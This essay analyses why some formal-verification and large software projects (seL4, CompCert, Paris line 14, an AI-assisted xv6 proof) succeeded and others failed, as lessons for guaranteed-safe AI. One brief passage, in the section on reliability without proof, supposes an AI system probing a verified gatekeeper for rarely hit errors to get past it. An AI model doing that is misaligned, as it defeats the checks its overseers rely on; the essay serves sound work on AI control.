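Current attempts to build guaranteed safe AI are too recent to judge as successes or failures, so the lessons have to come from older projects. The first seven projects in the table below fell short of their aims, while the last four, including the AI-written proof of the xv6 kernel, met theirs.

| Project | Size of specification | How settled the subject was | Could a machine check it? | Changed during building? | Modularity | Working versions along the way | Who could stop it |
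|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Automation System | Large, in prose | Controllers' needs unsettled | No | Over 500 times in 1990 alone | Five segments | Early demonstrations postponed or narrowed | FAA, Congress |
| Virtual Case File | 800 pages | Agents' needs unsettled | No | Yes | Eight parts, hard to combine | None in use | FBI |
| NHS programme | National plan, in prose | Local needs differed | No | Yes, towards local choice | Summary and detailed records | In stages, but late | Government |
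| PSOS | 400 pages | Needed new hardware | Yes | Yes, from loose to complete | Layers of modules | None | Government funders |
| VAX security kernel | Over 12,000 lines, unfinished | Existing computer and operating systems | Partly | Unclear | Layers | Prototype in 1984, field test in 1989 | Digital's managers |
| VIPER | Several levels of description | A simple processor | Yes | Unclear | Levels | Working chips | Defence ministry |
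| Cyc | About 30 million assertions | Everyday life, with no boundary | For consistency only | Constantly | Separate contexts | Yes, some sold | Lenat's company |
| seL4 | 4,900 lines | Similar kernels since the 1990s | Yes | About 300 times in the first stage of proof | Little inside the kernel | Prototype that ran real programs | Research institute |
| CompCert | About 4,200 lines | C and PowerPC long in use | Yes | Yes, to cover more of C | 14 passes | Yes | INRIA |
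| Line 14 | Part of a 110,000-line model | Rules agreed for a century | Yes | Unclear | Safety software kept separate | Earlier system on the RER | RATP |
| xv6 proof | 4,627 lines, plus a processor model | Existing teaching system | Yes | Repeatedly | Little at first | Kernel ran from the start | Two researchers |

A formal specification is clearly not enough. All four successes had one that a machine could check, but so did PSOS and VIPER. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a history of verification in American military computing, describes a dispute over what the term meant. In 1976 the US Department of Defense ordered Autodin II, a secure network built around a verified kernel, without properly defining "kernel" or the requirements for a formal specification. The definition of "formal specification" was later fought over in court. Autodin II eventually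 got its security certificate, but it was two and a half years late, and in 1982 the department cancelled it in favour of a more conventional design that relied on encryption.

Modularity doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures either, although Flyvbjerg recommends it. PSOS was neatly layered, but nobody built the whole system. seL4 succeeded even though almost everything in it depends on everything else.

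### Were the successes just small?

seL4 and CompCert are small, but line 14's safety software is about ten times as long as seL4, and engineers have since used the B method on larger systems. CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* gives figures for a shuttle line at Roissy airport near Paris, which opened in 2007. One of its two safety programs has 186,440 lines of code, and its developers completed 62,056 proofs. In New York, the on-board safety software for the Canarsie subway line is longer than all of line 14's safety software put together, according to *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*.

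The Canarsie software was longer and harder to write than Line 14's. Siemens' *B in large scale projects* (2007) calls it "a complexity step". Line 14 was a new line, and its software looked up values in tables that engineers had calculated beforehand. Canarsie was an old line that engineers had to refit, and its software calculates speed and energy continuously.

These cases show that small size cannot explain success in general, though size probably still matters for software like seL4, in which most parts depend on one another.

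At Canarsie, four people spent seven months turning the requirements into a formal specification. Three people then spent three months on refinement, three on proof and three on functional testing. The specification therefore took 28 of the 55 person-months, about three times as many as the 9 spent on proof, even though the central safety rule for trains was already a century old.

### Subjects with exact rules

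Another explanation is that the successes dealt with human-made things that already had exact rules. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with Leroy's paper on CompCert, notes that most software has no standard of correctness as clean as a compiler's. It raises the question of what correctness would mean for an operating system or a web browser, and predicts that people will revise specifications for such systems almost as often as the code.

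The seL4 team avoided much of this problem by verifying only the kernel's general mechanisms. Klein and colleagues list ten verified systems as recent breakthroughs, including compilers, a file system, a piece of cryptographic software and a program for managing academic conferences. None needs a model of the weather, the human body or an economy. People who work on verified software chose the list, so it's only suggestive.

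Rules can also look exact until someone tries to build a system that obeys them. From the 1970s, American military projects mostly defined computer security by two rules that the researchers David Bell and Leonard LaPadula had put into mathematical form. A program may not read data above its own security level, and a program that can read data at one level may not write to a lower one. The second rule stops a malicious program from copying secrets into a public file.

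A program that controls the printers must be able to read top-secret files to print them, so it may not write to the queue for the unclassified printer, and no one can print an unclassified memo. Designers had to exempt such programs from the second rule and then prove separately that each one was trustworthy. In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described a system that responds to any request by moving every file and every user to the lowest security level, and argued that it satisfied the model's main theorem. Researchers still disagreed about whether his example refuted the model, but by the late 1980s the model had lost its dominant position.

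Exact rules therefore help, but people may find out only through use whether the rules match what they intended. PSOS, the VAX kernel and VIPER also had subjects with exact rules, and fell short for other reasons. Line 14 is a partial exception among the successes, because its safety depends on brakes and wheels as well as software, although railway engineers had long experience of both.

### Doing a job that an earlier system had done

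Each of the four successes built on something that already worked. Klein and colleagues write that seL4's design drew on earlier systems, including a predecessor that runs in billions of devices. CompCert used textbook methods, and xv6 was already running when its verification began.

The railway engineers also had a failure to learn from. Atelier B's *The big picture* (2021), a set of slides about the main tool for the B method, says that "it all started with a failure" on Line D of the Lyon metro. Work on the line began in 1979, and its automatic pilot had budget and schedule problems until 1992. After that, RATP chose B for line 14. RATP, the French railways and a transport research institute also spent €3 million over five years strengthening the prototype tool.

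However, the FAA and the FBI were also replacing working systems. They lacked agreement on what the replacements should do differently. The FAA did much better with the Display System Replacement, which gave controllers new workstations similar to their old ones. Replacing a working system seems to help when the new one does nearly the same job, because people then already know what they want from it.

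In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360, divided the difficulties of software into accidental ones, which come from the tools programmers use, and essential ones, which come from what the software has to do. For example, software has to fit human institutions whose rules follow no single logic, and it is under constant pressure to change. Brooks thought deciding exactly what to build was the hardest part of a software project. He expected verification to be important for secure kernels, but pointed out that even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification.

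On Brooks's account, the successful projects inherited most of the answers to the essential questions. Kernel programmers, language committees and railway engineers had spent decades working out what the software should do, so the projects' builders could concentrate on proof. The xv6 project also fits this account, because AI agents did most of the proof work and the two researchers spent much of their time on specifications. If Brooks is right, better AI provers will help least where nobody has yet worked out what a system should do.

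### Who could change the specification, and how quickly

Neither seL4 nor CompCert was specification-first in the strict sense. Klein and colleagues say that being free to change seL4 during the proof was essential to finishing in the time available. In an interview with Kamburjan (2024), *On Mechanized Semantics for Verified Compilation*, Sandrine Blazy says the CompCert team also designed the compiler and its proof together. The two sometimes conflicted, because a choice that simplifies the proof can slow the program down. The team even tested part of its specification by turning the formal definition of C into a program that runs C code and trying it on both ordinary programs and strange, randomly generated ones.

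The best comparison comes from the System Development Corporation, a military contractor that worked on Autodin II and then on Blacker, a set of secure network devices. In the earlier work, specialists wrote formal specifications and handed them to programmers, who couldn't understand them. The company then gave the job to a separate team of mathematicians. The programmers departed from the design and finished first, so the mathematicians ended up deriving their specification from the finished code.

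For Blacker, which began in 1984, the company taught the programmers the formal notation, trained the mathematicians in the programming tools, and had the mathematicians review the code. The mathematicians wrote and proved each specification about three times on average before they were satisfied. Blacker received the highest American security rating in 1991. The company had failed earlier with separate teams, though by the time it succeeded with combined ones it also had more experience and better tools.

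The FAA changed its requirements hundreds of times, so change on its own doesn't help. The difference is probably how soon the people who make a change find out how much work it takes. When the seL4 team added a call that combined several existing ones, designing and writing it took a day, and updating the proof about a week at most. The FAA's changes had to go through a contract with IBM, and programmers might have to rewrite thousands of lines before anyone saw the result on a screen.

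The railway projects are an exception, because their engineers wrote formal requirements first and derived the code from them. This suggests that strict specification-first development can work when people understand the subject well. It also helps if a project can leave out the difficult parts. CompCert's first version didn't support C's "goto" statement or its longest integer type, and users could avoid them. A gatekeeper that didn't cover some kind of harm would be much less useful.

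### Narrow proofs, stable teams and cheap failure

In seL4 and line 14, a proof about one piece of software protects a lot of unproved code around it. This makes the proof manageable, but the VAX kernel and Autodin II used the same idea and their owners cancelled both.

Digital and Honeywell gave up on building formally verified systems more because of weak demand than because of problems with proof. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that Digital's engineers expected the VAX kernel to earn the highest security rating, and that it did very well in field tests. By then the computer it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer models, customers were moving to workstations, and export controls limited foreign sales. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to earn that rating, sold fewer than 30 copies. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that a formal proof would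 enlarge the market by at most 5%, so the company gave up formal work on it. Government buyers often asked for high security and then dropped the requirement.

RATP ordered line 14's software and needed it to open the line. CompCert found users in industries where regulators require strong evidence. Demand helps explain whether anyone uses verified software, but not why a proof succeeds, since seL4 and xv6 began as research.

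Small, stable teams were associated with success in most of the cases. The Virtual Case File went through fifteen key managers in a few years, while Leroy led CompCert throughout and two people directed the xv6 proof. But Lenat also led Cyc for decades with a committed team, so stability may keep a project going without making it succeed. Skill was scarce in the past. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an estimate from the early 1980s that fewer than 200 people could do this kind of verification, each at two to six lines of code a day.

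A low cost of failure is a poor explanation for why some projects succeeded. Line 14 had no drivers to fall back on, so a failed control system would have been very expensive for RATP. Cheap failure also doesn't make any single project more likely to succeed. It lets more people try and makes it easier for them to stop, as ARIA did with the machine-learning part of its programme. If failure is cheap, we should therefore expect many abandoned projects for every success we know about.

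### Reliable software without proof

Most reliable software has no proof, so seL4 and the others may owe their reliability to ordinary good engineering. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program proof, writes that in the 1970s it had been reasonable to expect errors to severely limit the size of programs. By 1996, telephone exchanges were running tens of millions of lines of code. Cook (2018), in *Software quality*, notes that systems had since grown far larger.

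Hoare credits strict reviews, testing, fixing errors in products already in use, and over-engineering. One example of over-engineering is a program that keeps checking a system's data tables and resets any suspicious entry to a safe value. Such checks have raised the average time between crashes from hours to months.

He compares bugs to two kinds of mosquito, one that bites at once and a far more numerous kind that hardly ever bites. Suppose customers of an old system report 100 new errors a year, each of which would recur only once in 5,000 years. The code must then contain about 500,000 such errors. Fixing 100 a year for a thousand years would remove only a fifth of them, but customers would hardly notice the rest.

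seL4's history fits this picture. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects in its C code before the proof of that code began in earnest. The proof then found another 144, most of them simple slips such as typing errors.

Hoare's argument depends on people using software in the same few ways. An attacker, or an AI system trying to get past a gatekeeper, would look for the errors that ordinary users rarely encounter. Good engineering can therefore explain why the telephone network works, but it gives us much less reason to trust a gatekeeper.

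Hoare advised researchers to concentrate on proving the most critical parts of large systems rather than everything. His examples were the rules for sharing resources and recovering from faults, where errors can escape tests for years. seL4 and line 14 both follow that advice. He also thought that by far the greatest number of cancelled projects had begun to fail while people were still studying the requirements. He gives no figures, but his view is consistent with Brooks's and with the FAA and FBI cases.

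### The abandoned projects

Nobody knows how many verification projects were abandoned. Government auditors must report on a failed public contract, but no auditor reports on a research group that gives up on a proof. The public record therefore probably makes requirements projects look worse than they are and proof projects look better.

A review of earlier work by Klein and colleagues allows a rough count. Including seL4, it names eight projects that tried to prove the code of a kernel or something similar:

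| Project | Result |
|---|---|
| UCLA Secure Unix | Unfinished |
| KIT | Finished, for a very simple kernel of 320 instructions |
| VFiasco | No substantial part of a kernel verified |
| Robin | The same |
| Verisoft | Some proofs unfinished, and the kernel about 100 times slower than normal |
| Verisoft XT | Gave up on Microsoft's Hyper-V and verified a small model system instead |
| Verve | Finished, for a minimal core that supports programs in one family of languages |
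| seL4 | Finished |

Three of the eight projects finished, and only seL4 covered a complete general-purpose kernel. That success rate is probably too high for the period, because the count leaves out groups that published nothing. It may be too low for 2026, since researchers have verified other kernels since then and AI agents have made proofs much less work.

Observers at the beginning of the century were more pessimistic. According to a 2002 *American Scientist* review of MacKenzie's book *Mechanizing Proof*, people seldom attempted proofs of large programs, and practical obstacles stopped most attempts long before philosophical ones mattered. For example, the instruction x = y + 1 appears to change only x. If x and y refer to the same place in memory, it changes y as well, and a proof has to rule this out everywhere. Clayton's *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks* describes the book as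 an account of how program verification came "to promise so much and deliver so little". CompCert and seL4 appeared within a decade of these reviews, so a poor record in one period is weak evidence about the next.

### Which explanations survive

The explanation that best fits the cases is that projects succeeded when people had already settled what the system should do, usually because an earlier system did nearly the same job. This condition held for all four successes but not for the Advanced Automation System, the Virtual Case File, the NHS programme or Cyc. The VAX kernel and VIPER met it fairly well, and their builders produced something that worked, though neither project finished its formal work.

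The second-best explanation is close contact between the people who write the specification, the code and the proof. seL4, CompCert, xv6 and Blacker support it well, but the railway projects succeeded with a more sequential process. A committed buyer explains which systems came into use, but has little bearing on whether anyone can complete the proof. Narrow proofs and stable expert teams probably help, but some failures had them too. Small size, modularity and being able to fail without serious consequences don't explain the difference between the successes and the failures.

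None of this is firm. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with success and half of all projects have it. The chance that four successes would all have it is 1 in 16. If we try seven unrelated features of this kind, the chance that at least one fits all four successes by luck is

1 − (15/16)⁷ ≈ 36%

The features also tend to occur together. A subject with exact rules is more likely to have a working predecessor, and a predecessor is more likely to have left behind a small group of experts. Eleven cases are too few to tell which of these features caused the successes. The evidence that a settled subject helps is stronger than this calculation suggests, because Brooks and Hoare reached similar conclusions from other projects, years before seL4 and CompCert existed.

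A fairer test needs a list of projects drawn up before anyone knows which will succeed. ARIA's cybersecurity programme could provide a small list if it publishes what each team set out to prove and reports on the teams that give up as well as those that finish.
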